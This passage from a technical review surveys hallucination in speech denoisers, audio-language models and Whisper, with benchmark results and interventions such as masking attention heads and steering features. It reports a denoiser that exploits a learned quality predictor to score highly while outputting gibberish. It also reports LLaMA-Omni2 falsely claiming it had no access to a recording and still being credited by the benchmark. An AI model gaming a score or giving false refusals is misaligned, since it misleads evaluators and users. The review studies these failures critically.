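L_spec measures the difference between the spectrograms of the output and the clean speech, D(x̂) is the predictor's score for the output, and α now sets the balance between the two. The team trained eleven denoisers, with α ranging from 1 (only the comparison with clean speech) to 0 (only the predictor).

Clean speech had an average score of 0.67 and noisy speech 0.58. With α at 0.9, the denoiser's output scored 0.68, slightly higher than clean speech. With α at 0, the denoiser learned to exploit the predictor, and its output scored 0.88 even though it did not resemble the input at all and had an SI-SDR of about −30 dB.

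The speech-like sound in the opening half second was part of this. It grew stronger as the predictor's influence increased and sounded much the same in every file. The researchers suspect that the predictor had learned to associate this kind of sound with high ratings, and that the denoiser put it where it would interfere least, since recordings in this collection usually begin with a short stretch without speech. In a listening test with 16 people, the ratings suggested that listeners noticed the sound but treated it as background noise.

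The collection also contains clean recordings, and a loss that compares the output with them penalises any added sound. A developer who trains only on real noisy recordings lacks this safeguard. Close's team cites a 2023 competition in which a denoiser trained to maximise its score from DNSMOS, another quality predictor, had the highest predicted quality of all the entries. It came last among the entries that went on to a listening test.

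A predictor's scores can also be misleading when the denoiser was never trained against it. In de Oliveira's 2025 experiment, DistillMOS, a recent quality predictor, consistently gave the gibberish good scores. This is reasonable for a measure of sound quality, because the gibberish sounded clear. But it is a problem when developers use such scores alone to decide which denoiser is best.

### Recognisers as judges of denoisers

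Developers can combine a quality score with a recogniser's word error rate, which falls if the denoiser keeps the words intact. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) tested how well this works. Twenty people and seven recognisers transcribed the same noisy recordings and the outputs of five denoisers.

Listeners got 85.6% of the words right in the untreated noisy recordings, and every denoiser made the speech harder to understand. They got 81.2% right after NCSN++M, a discriminative model, and only 69.0% after SGMSE+. The quality predictor SCOREQ ranked SGMSE+ first of the five denoisers.

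Recent recognisers ranked the audio much as the human listeners did. Parakeet and three of the four Whisper models produced exactly the same ranking as the listeners, while QuartzNet's ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with theirs. But the strongest recognisers also recognised more words than the listeners did. Parakeet got 95.0% of the words right in the noisy recordings, almost ten percentage points more than the listeners. A recogniser that good can guess a damaged word from its context, so its score may not reflect damage that a person would hear.

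The 2025 and 2026 papers recommend different recognisers for different tasks. A strong recogniser is the better substitute for a person when ranking denoisers against a correct transcript, but a weaker one is more useful for detecting odd sounds without a transcript because it corrects them less. Neither paper tests recognisers for evaluating denoised recordings in which nobody spoke.

Using Whisper as a judge requires care because it sometimes gets stuck repeating text. On one clip, it made about 22 errors for every word spoken. The researchers therefore set negative accuracies to zero. Without this rule, the correlation between the English-only Whisper model's average scores and the listeners' fell from 0.99 to 0.50.

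### PASE, StuPASE and AuraSE

Some recent generative denoisers are designed to hallucinate less. *PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes linguistic hallucination, where the denoiser changes the words, from acoustic hallucination, where it changes the speaker's voice. PASE builds on WavLM, a network trained to fill in hidden stretches of speech recordings. The team gave clean speech to one copy of WavLM and trained a second copy to produce the same internal vectors from a noisy version of that speech. A vocoder, a network that produces a waveform from a more compact description of the sound, then turns the second copy's vectors into speech. The vocoder uses vectors from WavLM's last layer, which mainly represent phonemes, and from its first layer, which keep more of the speaker's voice.

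*StuPASE* (Rong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first stage and replaces the second with a flow-matching model, to make the result sound more like a studio recording. *AuraSE* (Shen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, gives a flow-matching denoiser a transcript of the noisy recording as a guide. It then trains the denoiser further by generating several versions of each recording, scoring them for quality and faithfulness, and making the better ones more likely.

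The table shows the word error rates from the three papers. Each column is a different test, and a dash means the team did not include that model.

| Audio | *PASE* test | *StuPASE* test | *AuraSE* test, no echo | *AuraSE* test, echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 14.35% | 14.74% | 9.02% | 10.82% |
| TF-GridNet (discriminative) | 9.93% | 13.46% | – | – |
| FlowSE | 30.13% | 27.84% | 9.06% | 10.20% |
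| StoRM | 45.94% | – | 9.84% | 27.61% |
| LLaSE-G1 | 36.58% | – | 17.62% | 28.78% |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 21.32% | 25.97% | – | – |
| PASE | 7.49% | 13.95% | 8.05% | 10.39% |
| StuPASE | – | 11.57% | – | – |
| AuraSE | – | – | 6.98% | 8.22% |

Most of the older generative denoisers made the speech harder to recognise. Adobe's tool had the highest predicted quality in the *PASE* test, above even the clean recordings, but its word error rate was one and a half times that of the noisy recordings. Users have also reported voices in wordless music processed with the tool.

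PASE's advantage depends on the test. PASE almost halved the word error rate in its own paper but barely reduced it in the *StuPASE* test, where the discriminative TF-GridNet did slightly better. The first test used the OWSM recogniser. The second used Whisper large-v3 and included rooms with stronger echoes, which PASE had not learned to remove well. *AuraSE* confirms a modest benefit for PASE on another group's recordings.

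AuraSE has the lowest error rates in its test, but the comparison favours it somewhat. Whisper large-v3 both produced the transcripts that guided AuraSE and scored the results, and the extra training aimed partly for a low word error rate. Shen's team points out that the results were scored against the correct transcripts, so copying one of Whisper's mistakes would have raised AuraSE's error rate. In a blind test on real recordings, 15 experienced listeners also preferred AuraSE, giving it an average of 3.74 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for PASE.

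These results complicate the idea that a strong prior causes hallucination. When Rong's team trained PASE's first stage from scratch instead of starting from WavLM, the word error rate rose from 7.6% to 38.6%. WavLM's pretraining on speech presumably helped the denoiser rule out sequences of sounds that nobody would say. But all the training examples contained speech. If the input were only the sound of a washing machine, the same prior might make any syllable PASE hallucinated more convincing.

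A wrong transcript could also mislead AuraSE. In a smaller test, the version before the extra training had a word error rate of 8.8% with Whisper's transcripts and 12.5% without a transcript, so it makes considerable use of the text. Whisper often writes "thank you" for noise. AuraSE would then receive a recording without speech and a transcript with words in it, and the results on speech do not show which of the two it would follow.

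### Does a more detailed input prevent invention?

Some models trained only on speech can handle other sounds. Luo, Miao and Duan (2025), in *WaveFM*, trained a vocoder on about 1,000 hours of people reading aloud and then tested it on music. Ten listeners rated, on a five-point scale, how closely its output matched the original recordings. The vocoder scored 4.19 for speech and 4.05 for music, while the real recordings scored 4.41 and 4.38. Seven other versions and models scored only 0.15 to 0.28 points lower for music than for speech. Singing may have raised the music scores, since the test included separate vocal tracks as well as drums, bass and other instruments. The paper does not give the listeners' scores for each.

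One explanation is that the vocoder has little to fill in. Its input is a spectrogram with 100 frequency bands and about 94 columns per second, which already shows when a drum sounds and at which frequencies, so the model mainly has to reconstruct the exact shape of the waves. A denoiser gets far less information from speech deeply buried in noise, and Shetu's team saw more invented content in that case.

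The two models also learn different tasks. A vocoder is trained to reproduce everything in the spectrogram, a skill that carries over to a drum, while a speech denoiser is trained to discard whatever is not speech. Detail alone cannot explain the different results, because a denoiser that deletes a guitar also receives a detailed recording of it, and a clearer recording may only make the guitar easier to discard.

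Work on animal calls supports this. Miron and colleagues report that existing denoising models often perform poorly across the variety of species and recording conditions. Results improved significantly when they slowed down or sped up the recordings to bring the calls into the range of human speech. The researchers attribute this to the models applying what they have learned about vowels and phonemes. Changing the speed adds no detail to a recording, so the improvement probably comes from making the calls more like what the models had learned to keep.

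The team used the denoised calls only as approximate targets for training a new model, so the reuse of speech denoisers on animals is a weaker counter-example than the vocoder. A fairer test of the role of detail would be to train two copies of one network on the same speech, one to reproduce its input and the other to remove noise from it, and then give both the same recordings of guitars and birds.

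## Music models and general audio models given the wrong kind of sound

LLark, a model that answers written questions about music recordings, described other sounds as music, much as a model trained on speech may tend to return speech for any sound. Its encoder, Jukebox, turns 25 seconds of audio into vectors, and the language model Llama 2 writes the answer. In *LLARK*, Gardner, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained it with 1.2 million questions and answers about some 164,000 tracks. Given birdsong followed by bells, it described a piano, a cello and a synthesiser. Given a Christmas jingle made of burps and farts, it described drums and synthesisers at "171.4 beats per minute".

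Both recordings contain some music, so a correct description would have mentioned bells or a tune, but neither contains a cello or a drum kit. The researchers present these as examples and do not count how often such errors occur.

The LLark paper suggests two causes for the model's mistakes on sounds that are not music. Jukebox, which converts audio into vectors for LLark, was trained only on music, so its vectors may carry little information about other sounds. The data used to fine-tune LLark were also almost all music. The paper does not test which cause matters more. The way the training answers were produced may also have contributed. Versions of ChatGPT wrote them from facts about each track, including a tempo, a key and chords estimated by software, so LLark rarely, if ever, saw a recording for which "no tempo" was the right answer.

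The proposed remedy is to add background noise, speech and sound effects to the training data. A small amount may not be enough. The two failures came from MusicCaps, which contains many non-musical recordings. Part of MusicCaps was already in LLark's training data, where it made up less than 2% of the tracks.

### Models trained on all kinds of sound

Audio-language models also answer written questions about recordings, but their developers apply this remedy on a large scale by training them on speech, music and other sounds. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such model, Kimi-Audio, was pretrained on more than 13 million hours of audio.

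Many of these models recognise non-speech sounds well. In *AQUA-Bench*, Kuan and Lee (2026) asked models to choose from a list which animal was in a recording. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 96.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.8%.

Music models and general audio models can still invent speech. *HalluAudio* contains 5,720 questions about recordings from existing collections of speech, sounds and music. Its developers wrote question templates, filled them with correct or deliberately wrong details, and had people check the results in three rounds. In one task, models are asked "What does the speaker say in the recording?" about each of 192 recordings without intelligible speech.

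MiMo-Audio's answer "Thank you for watching!" was for a clip from this task. For the same clip, Gemini 2.5 Flash output "She asked if I had seen the movie", and GPT-4o-Audio output a sentence about rising tuition costs. Step-Audio-2 correctly identified the clip as white noise.

### What the HalluAudio scores measure

Ten of the eleven models scored between 0% and 8.4% on the task, and the other, LLaMA-Omni2, scored 99.93%. The scores are accuracies, so lower is worse. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal both scored 0.00%, which can't be an error rate because both invented speech in the example.

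In the example, LLaMA-Omni2 answered that it had no access to the recording. The scoring program labels such answers as refusals, and the high score suggests that it counted them as correct. The model deserves some credit for not inventing speech, but its answer was false, because it had received the recording, and didn't describe the sound. The benchmark also never pairs this question with a recording of a clear voice, so a model that always answered that it had no access would get full marks, just as a speech recogniser that never produced any text would in a test without speech.

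*HalluAudio* treats refusals inconsistently. Another task asks what a woman says in a recording where no woman speaks. The paper lists a similar refusal from LLaMA-Omni2 as an error, and the model scores 12.94% on the task.

A low score does not always mean that a model invented speech. Pengi, an older model, scored 0.00%, but its answer in the example was "static", which is a fair description of noise. When Soi and colleagues had people judge 1,000 answers to *HalluAudio* questions, the judges found much less hallucination than the benchmark's scoring indicated.

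The published figure of 99.93% also doesn't match the described method. The scores are supposed to be averages over three runs, and a single wrong answer in three runs of 192 questions would give 99.83%. The figure must come from a different number of questions or another calculation. The scores therefore show that most models seldom gave an accepted answer, but they don't measure how often the models invented words.

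### An unfamiliar sound or a misleading question

A model asked what the speaker says in a recording without speech could fail because it mistakes noise for a voice, or because it relies on the question's implication that there is a speaker instead of on the recording. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to change the sound and the question one at a time.

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) added white noise to recordings but kept the original questions. At the highest level, the noise had 100 times the power of the original sound and left almost nothing else audible. Audio Flamingo 3 sometimes explained its answers by referring to sounds that were not there, while Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes reported that it could hear nothing. The questions were ordinary, but they still implied that there was something to hear.

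Models can also guess answers from the questions alone. When Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025) replaced the recordings in their *MMAU-Pro* test with noise, Audio Flamingo 3's score fell only from 51.7% to 47.2%. Random guessing would score about 23%, so most of the model's success did not depend on the recordings. If its training questions were equally easy to guess, it could have learned to answer many of them without using the sound.

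Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, kept the recording the same and changed the question. They took recordings of everyday sounds and music from three public collections and asked about sounds that were absent from each one. Some of the absent sounds were plausible in the scene, such as a dog in an outdoor recording, and others were unlikely. They asked directly whether the sound was present, and also asked questions that assumed it was, such as how far away it was.

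Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered that no seagulls were audible in a recording of ocean waves, but when asked how far away the seagulls seemed, it described them. The table shows how often each model responded as if an absent sound were present.

| Model | Unlikely sound, asked directly | Unlikely sound, presupposed | Plausible sound, asked directly | Plausible sound, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
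| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9% | 59.7% | 22.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 24.4% | 84.4% | 64.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6% | 76.3% | 21.4% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6% | 68.7% | 28.3% | 79.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9% | 87.1% | 15.6% | 89.0% |
| R1-AQA | 71.7% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 77.6% |

Five of the six models made errors much more often when the question presupposed an absent sound than when it asked directly whether the sound was present. The recordings were the same, so an unfamiliar sound cannot explain the difference. R1-AQA was the exception because it usually said the absent sound was present even when asked directly.

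The correct answer to the direct questions is always "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" does well on them. Audio Flamingo 3 may be such a model. In *HalluAudio*, it scored 83.7% on questions about deliberately mismatched sounds but 27.0% on ordinary questions about whether a sound was present. Kimi-Audio showed the opposite pattern, with 6.4% and 93.6%. Qwen2.5-Omni did well on both kinds (98.2% and 88.0%), yet it accepted most of the false premises in Seth's test, so a habit of answering "no" cannot fully explain the gap between direct and presupposing questions.

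When the team added "Let's think step by step" to the questions to prompt more reasoning, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted fewer unlikely sounds in direct questions (13.6%) but more in questions that assumed the sounds were present (82.9%).

### Failures on sounds that a model recognises

A model can fail even when it has identified the sound correctly. After the animal test, Kuan and Lee replaced the right animal in the list with "None of the above". They scored each model only on recordings whose animal it had named correctly before. Qwen2.5-Omni chose "None of the above" for 20.5% of these, and Audio Flamingo 3 for 0.7%. Otherwise the models mostly picked a wrong animal. All the models did better when told to choose "None of the above" if no answer fitted, so part of the failure was a tendency to pick an animal from the list.

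The problem also occurs with ordinary speech. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, played Qwen2-Audio recordings of people reading passages aloud and asked it 235 questions that the passages did not answer. The model answered 94.0% of them, and 69.8% when the prompt included a sentence permitting it to decline.

For comparison, the team gave Whisper's transcripts of the passages to Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only language model. It answered 87.2% of the same questions, or 67.7% when allowed to decline. A model that never receives the sound can therefore fail almost as often.

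Transcription errors explain part of this. On a smaller set of questions, with permission to decline, the text model answered 65.9% when people had read the passages aloud but only 11.1% when the passages were in a synthetic voice, which is easier to transcribe. Qwen2-Audio answered about as often with either kind of voice, so a clearer recording did not help it recognise that an answer was missing.

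### The newest models

*MISHAP-Bench*, published in September 2026, has 12,000 questions about 3,000 recordings. The models tested include Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released a month before the paper. Half of the questions contain a false premise about the recording, such as asking how many times a cat meows when only a doorbell is audible. The other half ask for facts from outside the recording, and some of these include a false claim or an invented source. Another language model judges whether each answer contains unsupported claims. In a sample, it agreed with human judges 90.1% of the time.

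Gemini 3.7 Flash gave unsupported answers to 36.5% of all questions, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, from April 2026, did so for 47.5%. The much older Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest rate, 36.1%, partly because it often declined to answer. When the recording was of speech or everyday sounds, it declined to answer about three-quarters of the questions about outside facts. On questions about details that no recording could establish, such as who made the recording and with which microphone, Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsupported answers 1.4% of the time, compared with 34.2% for Gemini.

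When a question contained a false premise about the recording, the share of unsupported answers varied widely with the kind of sound. The table shows this share for six of the ten models.

| Model | Music | Other sounds | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.6% | 62.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.8% | 50.6% | 37.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.5% | 71.8% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 84.5% | 82.2% | 38.0% |
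| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.7% | 69.4% | 48.5% |
| MiMo-Audio | 87.2% | 84.5% | 63.9% |

A misleading question is much more likely to fool a model when the recording is of music or other sounds than when it is of speech. Soi and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can check the question's premise against the words in speech. For example, a question may claim that a speaker never mentions William when the name can be heard in the recording.

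Some of the gap may come from the scoring. The judge reads a written description of each recording instead of listening to it. For speech, the description is a transcript, which should include every word, but a caption for a street scene can leave out a faint bell. A model that correctly mentioned the bell might then be marked wrong. The music results may also not be typical of songs or orchestral pieces, because one of the two music collections consists of strokes on the mridangam, a South Indian drum.

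### What broader training data can fix

LLark mistakenly described other sounds as music. Broader training data appear to fix much of this problem, since newer models can usually name an animal or an instrument. Some can also recognise when there is no speech. In examples from *MECAT*, Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were asked to describe the speech in a silent clip, and both reported that it contained none.

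Recognising more sounds does not teach a model to reject a false premise. To learn that, it probably needs training questions where rejecting the premise is the right answer. Similarly, the image classifier in the experiment by Kang, Setlur and colleagues never abstained because abstaining had never been correct in training.

Seth and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni further on 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers, including some about sounds that were present, so that it would not learn to deny everything. When questions presupposed a sound that was absent, the share of false premises the model accepted fell from 68.7% to 39.0% for unlikely sounds and from 79.2% to 40.2% for plausible ones. But when asked directly about plausible sounds that were absent, it made more errors, up from 28.3% to 33.2%.

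## What happens inside a recogniser when it invents text

When Whisper writes "thank you" over the sound of a fan, it may have mistaken the fan for a voice. Or its internal signals may indicate that nobody is speaking, and the decoder writes a phrase anyway. In the second case, software could use those signals to discard the text.

Whisper's encoder distinguishes many non-speech sounds. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov examined it with sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate the numbers inside a model into a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, so a person can often work out what each one responds to. In large-v3, one feature was active during the silence before speech and another for noise at the start of a recording. A search aimed at background noise found features for laughter, keyboard clacking, and bird and insect calls.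 Sadov labelled the features from the recordings that activated them most, so the labels are rough.

Sadov also cites a 2023 study in which Gong and colleagues used a simple classifier to show that information about background sounds survives into the deepest layers of Whisper's encoder. The decoder therefore receives this information, as the "meow" transcripts suggested. It is less clear what the decoder does with it.

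### Low confidence as a warning sign

An early test suggested that a recogniser's own probabilities could reveal unfamiliar input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small CTC recogniser on TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences. They mixed the test recordings with eight kinds of noise, such as trains and restaurants, at an SNR of about 5 dB. A listener could still hear the speakers clearly, but the recogniser's errors more than doubled.

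Each recording's confidence score was the probability the recogniser gave its preferred label. In random pairs of one clean and one noisy recording, the clean one scored higher 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the noise. Guessing would give 50%. In pairs of English and Chinese speech, the English recording scored higher 85% of the time.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's method worked only after they removed the blank label from the calculation, because the confident blanks in most frames hide the differences between recordings. Removing the label makes it hard to predict the score for a recording of a fan, where a confident blank is the right answer. They tested no recordings without speech.

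A second network in the same paper labelled the speech sound in each short frame. Noise barely raised its error rate, from 29.7% to 30.4%, and its confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar recordings only 80% of the time on average. Confidence therefore seems to depend more on how much an input impairs a network's accuracy than on how unfamiliar the input is. An extra network, trained on speech with artificial noise added, raised the average to 97%.

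Whisper's confidence is harder to interpret because it depends on the text as well as the sound. A stock phrase can therefore get a high confidence score even when Whisper has invented it, as with the 100 wordless clips.

### The rules in Whisper's software

Whisper's no-speech probability is a more direct signal. The no-speech token competes with 99 language tokens for one position before the text, so when its probability is 0.05, the language tokens normally hold most of the remaining 0.95. The no-speech probability is fixed before the decoder writes a word, so, as OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* notes, it does not depend on which text the decoder then chooses.

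Alongside this probability and the average log-probability of the text, OpenAI's software uses a compression ratio, which Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives as

compression ratio = length of the text / length of the compressed text

Compression programs shorten repeated passages, so a high ratio indicates looping. If a loop of 300 characters shrinks to 30, its ratio is 10.

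The software first decodes a segment at temperature zero, without randomness. If the average log-probability is below −1 or the compression ratio is above 2.4, it retries up to five times with more randomness. It discards the text as silence only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. An invented "thank you" with an average log-probability above −1 therefore stays even when the no-speech probability is 0.99, and it is too short for the compression check to catch.

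The checks can also interfere with each other. OpenAI changed the software to skip the retries whenever the no-speech probability was high, which saved computation. But if the text had failed only the compression check, a later step did not count the segment as silent, so a loop could stay in the transcript. OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected this by requiring a low average log-probability both to skip the retries and to count the segment as silent.

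The documentation for OpenAI's online transcription service gives a different rule, which treats a segment as silent if the no-speech probability is "higher than 1.0" and the average log-probability is below −1. No probability can exceed 1, so a developer who followed this rule literally would never discard any segments as silent.

Radford and colleagues found that adding the silence rule lowered the average word error rate on long recordings of speech from 10.6% to 10.2%. The rate fell most on clips from a television comedy show, from 5.71% to 4.61%, and rose slightly on one of the seven collections. The researchers describe the whole set of rules as a workaround for the model's noisy predictions.

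### Does Whisper detect the absence of speech?

Whether Whisper detects the absence of speech and writes text anyway seems to depend on the version. The earlier comparison of two scoring rules suggests that Whisper small often does this with city noise, rating a clip as probably speechless while still giving its invented text a high probability.

Large-v3 more often gives no such warning. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports that 72.55% of the UrbanSound8K clips still had text after the software discarded all output with a no-speech probability above 0.5. For all of those clips, the model assigned speech a probability of at least 0.5.

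The signal is much more reliable when the recording does contain speech. With the same threshold, the software wrongly discarded only 0.08% of the clean LibriSpeech recordings and none of the harder ones. Although a low no-speech probability is weak evidence that somebody is speaking, a high one is therefore strong evidence that nobody is, at least when the alternative is audiobook speech.

### Switching off attention heads

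Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of large-v3's decoder that produce the invented text. Each of its 32 layers contains 20 self-attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. These heads receive information about the sound only indirectly, because other units in each layer process the encoder's output.

The team masked (switched off) one head number at a time and ran the model on UrbanSound8K. Masking any one of eight numbers reduced the rate of invented text, and masking number 1 reduced it by more than 30%. The team calls the other 12 heads robust to noise because masking them increased the rate. But the unaltered model already produced text for 99.97% of the 8,732 clips, so masking can have added at most two or three more.

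The team then masked the most influential heads at the same time. It also retrained heads 1, 6 and 11 on 105 hours of music and noise paired with empty transcripts, while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

| Change to large-v3 | Clips with text | WER, clean LibriSpeech | WER, harder LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1 and 6 masked | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
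| Heads 1 and 11 masked | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| Heads 6 and 11 masked | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 masked | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 masked | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Three heads retrained, 3 epochs | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Three heads retrained, 5 epochs | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained, 3 epochs | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Wang's team concludes that heads 1, 6 and 11 account for over 75% of the hallucinations, but the table does not support such a simple division. If each head contributed its own share, masking more of them would always reduce hallucinations. Yet masking head 0 as well raised the rate from 24.10% to 28.91%, and masking heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than masking head 1 alone. The effect on speech recognition is just as irregular. The word error rate on clean speech was 5.70% with heads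 1 and 6 masked, and fell to 3.57% when head 11 was masked too.

"Three heads" also understates the size of the change. Each head number refers to one head in every layer, so masking three numbers switches off 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads. Heads with the same number in different layers don't necessarily do similar work. Masking the heads one layer at a time would show whether a few of the 96 cause most of the effect.

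Retraining the three heads led to less invented text than masking them, with almost no loss of accuracy. The number of transcripts longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. Since the heads can stay in use without producing much invented text, they evidently do more than cause errors.

The retraining used no speech, so a model could get every training example right by never writing anything. The model learned to do that when its whole decoder was retrained, but it kept its ability to transcribe when only three head numbers could change. This may be because they were the right heads, or because so little of the model could change in five epochs. Retraining three other head numbers would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not include that test.

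The paper also does not mention whether the team kept the standard setting that prevents the model from ending the transcript at the first token. Hugging Face's library applies this setting too. The setting could partly explain why the starting rate, which counts even a full stop as text, was so close to 100%.

### Steering the encoder

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) intervened before the decoder. They trained sparse autoencoders on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. For Whisper small, each autoencoder turns the 768 numbers that describe a moment of sound into 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original numbers from those features.

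To find features linked to false detections of speech, the team ran Whisper on clips without speech and marked those with a no-speech probability below 0.5. A simple classifier then learned to predict the marks from the features. The team took the 100 features with the largest weights and changed their values while Whisper was running:

h′ = D(E(h) + αs), where sⱼ = −sign(βⱼ)

Here h is the encoder's original signal, and E and D are the two halves of the autoencoder. The number βⱼ is the classifier's weight for feature j, and α sets the strength of the change. The change lowers the values of features that predicted false detections, raises the values of those that predicted correct rejections, and leaves the rest unchanged.

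| Setting | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM | WER, clean LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33% | 26% | 51% | 5.2% |
| α = 1 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |
| α = 3 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 98.4% |

The first three columns give the share of clips in each of three sound collections that received a no-speech probability below 0.5. Moderate steering cut the average from 37% to 11%. Strong steering nearly eliminated false detections but destroyed recognition, much as retraining the whole decoder did.

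Some of the improvement on WHAM did not come from steering. Aparin and colleagues report in an appendix that passing the signal through the autoencoder without changing any feature reduced false detections there from 51% to 36%. They do not know why. The reconstruction loses some detail, and perhaps some of that detail had caused Whisper to detect speech.

The team also tried a simpler method, shifting the encoder's signal along the average difference between falsely detected and correctly rejected clips. A shift calculated from MUSAN reduced false detections on all three collections. One calculated from WHAM increased them, even on WHAM itself, where they rose from 51% to 57%. The two groups apparently do not differ along a single direction that can be calculated from whichever noise collection is used.

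*AudioSAE* measures the no-speech probability rather than the text, so a 70% cut in false detections does not mean 70% fewer invented transcripts. Under OpenAI's rule, a phrase with a high average probability stays in the transcript no matter how much steering raises the no-speech probability. Steering may also change the text itself, since the decoder's input is the altered signal, but these results do not show whether it does.

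The paper also gives conflicting locations for the intervention. One passage places the autoencoder after the eighth of the encoder's 12 layers, and another places it on the last.

### Removing a direction from the decoder

The projection paper intervenes late in the decoder. Its authors, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, ran Whisper on 1,200 ESC-50 clips and recorded the decoder's internal vectors. They divided the clips into those that produced text and those that Whisper correctly rejected, subtracted the vectors of the second group from those of the first, and calculated the main directions in which the two differed. While Whisper is transcribing, the method removes the part of each vector that lies along those directions:

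h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Each row of B is one direction to remove, and α is the strength of the removal. For example, if h is (3, 4) and B is (1, 0), full strength gives (0, 4) and half strength gives (1.5, 4). The edit to large-v3 removed four directions at full strength, at layer 28 of 32. Changes to early layers had little effect.

The vectors in each pair came from unrelated recordings, such as a rooster and a car horn, so the directions may also reflect other differences between the clips. The paper's baselines do not include removing random directions, which would have been a useful comparison.

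The always-on version applies the projection to every recording. The gated version first runs Whisper normally and applies the projection only if the no-speech probability reaches a low threshold (0.05 for large-v3). Averaged over three models and three sound collections, the rate of invented text fell from 31.31% to 2.44% with the always-on version and to 3.74% with the gated one. The 31.31% average includes the doubtful FSD50K figure discussed earlier.

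| Model | Text on non-speech, unedited | Always on | Gated | Speech rejected when gated, clean | Speech rejected when gated, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 19.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0.41% | 2.58% |
| Medium | 27.7% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.07% | 9.97% |
| Large-v3 | 47.2% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 2.86% | 1.40% |

The last two columns give the share of LibriSpeech recordings that the software discarded as containing no speech. The gate helps large-v3 most, since the always-on version discarded 10.50% of the clean recordings and 11.47% of the harder ones. For medium, even the gated version discarded nearly a tenth of the harder recordings.

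These losses probably explain most of the fall in accuracy. With the gate, large-v3's word error rate on clean speech rose by 2.1 points, and the software rejected 2.86% of the recordings. Every word in a rejected recording counts as an error. The projection therefore seems to make Whisper discard more recordings without garbling many of the words in the rest.

It reduces invented text in the same way. The projection raises the no-speech probability of non-speech clips, and the software then discards their text. Whisper may still produce "thank you" for many of them. The directions may also reflect this rejection, because the authors sorted the clips by whether Whisper rejected them.

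### A weak signal below the threshold

The authors tried several gates on the 1,200 ESC-50 clips. The results reveal something about large-v3 that the paper does not discuss.

| Gate | Clips that kept their text | WER, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.2% | 6.96% |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 5.32% |
| 0.10 | 23.9% | 4.34% |
| 0.15 | 30.8% | 4.25% |
| No projection | 41.9% | 3.96% |

Raising the gate from 0.03 to 0.15 let 28.6% of the clips keep their text again. Only the gate changed, so these clips must have a no-speech probability between 0.03 and 0.15. They make up about two-thirds of the 41.9% that keep their text with the unedited model.

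For most recordings of clean speech, the no-speech probability is close to zero. A value of 0.1 may therefore be unusually high, even though it suggests confidence that somebody is talking. Large-v3 often does raise the probability when speech is absent, but by far too little to reach the standard threshold of 0.6. Hendrycks and Gimpel similarly found that their networks' probabilities were misleading in themselves but useful for comparing one input with another.

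A much lower threshold might then remove a lot of invented text without any projection. The paper tested thresholds for the unedited large-v3 only down to 0.5. The lowest threshold it tested for medium, 0.4, reduced the average rate of invented text from 29.49% to 13.08% and raised the share of rejected speech from 0.14% to 0.80%. With the standard threshold, the projection reduced the rate of invented text to 5.09% but rejected 7.03% of the speech.

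Lowering the threshold for large-v3 would discard any speech recording with a no-speech probability above it, which limits how far a developer could lower it. A threshold of 0.05 would discard at least 2.86% of the clean LibriSpeech recordings, because the gated version rejected that share and could reject only recordings with a probability of at least 0.05. The full share could be much higher, and the threshold might discard faint or unusual speech more often than audiobooks.

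### Why three interventions point to three places

Wang's team changed self-attention heads throughout the decoder, the *AudioSAE* team changed the encoder, and the projection paper's team changed a layer near the decoder's end. All three changes had large effects. The encoder feeds the decoder, and each decoder layer feeds the next, so a change at any point can alter the result even if the fault lies elsewhere. The three results therefore do not show that invented text has three separate origins.

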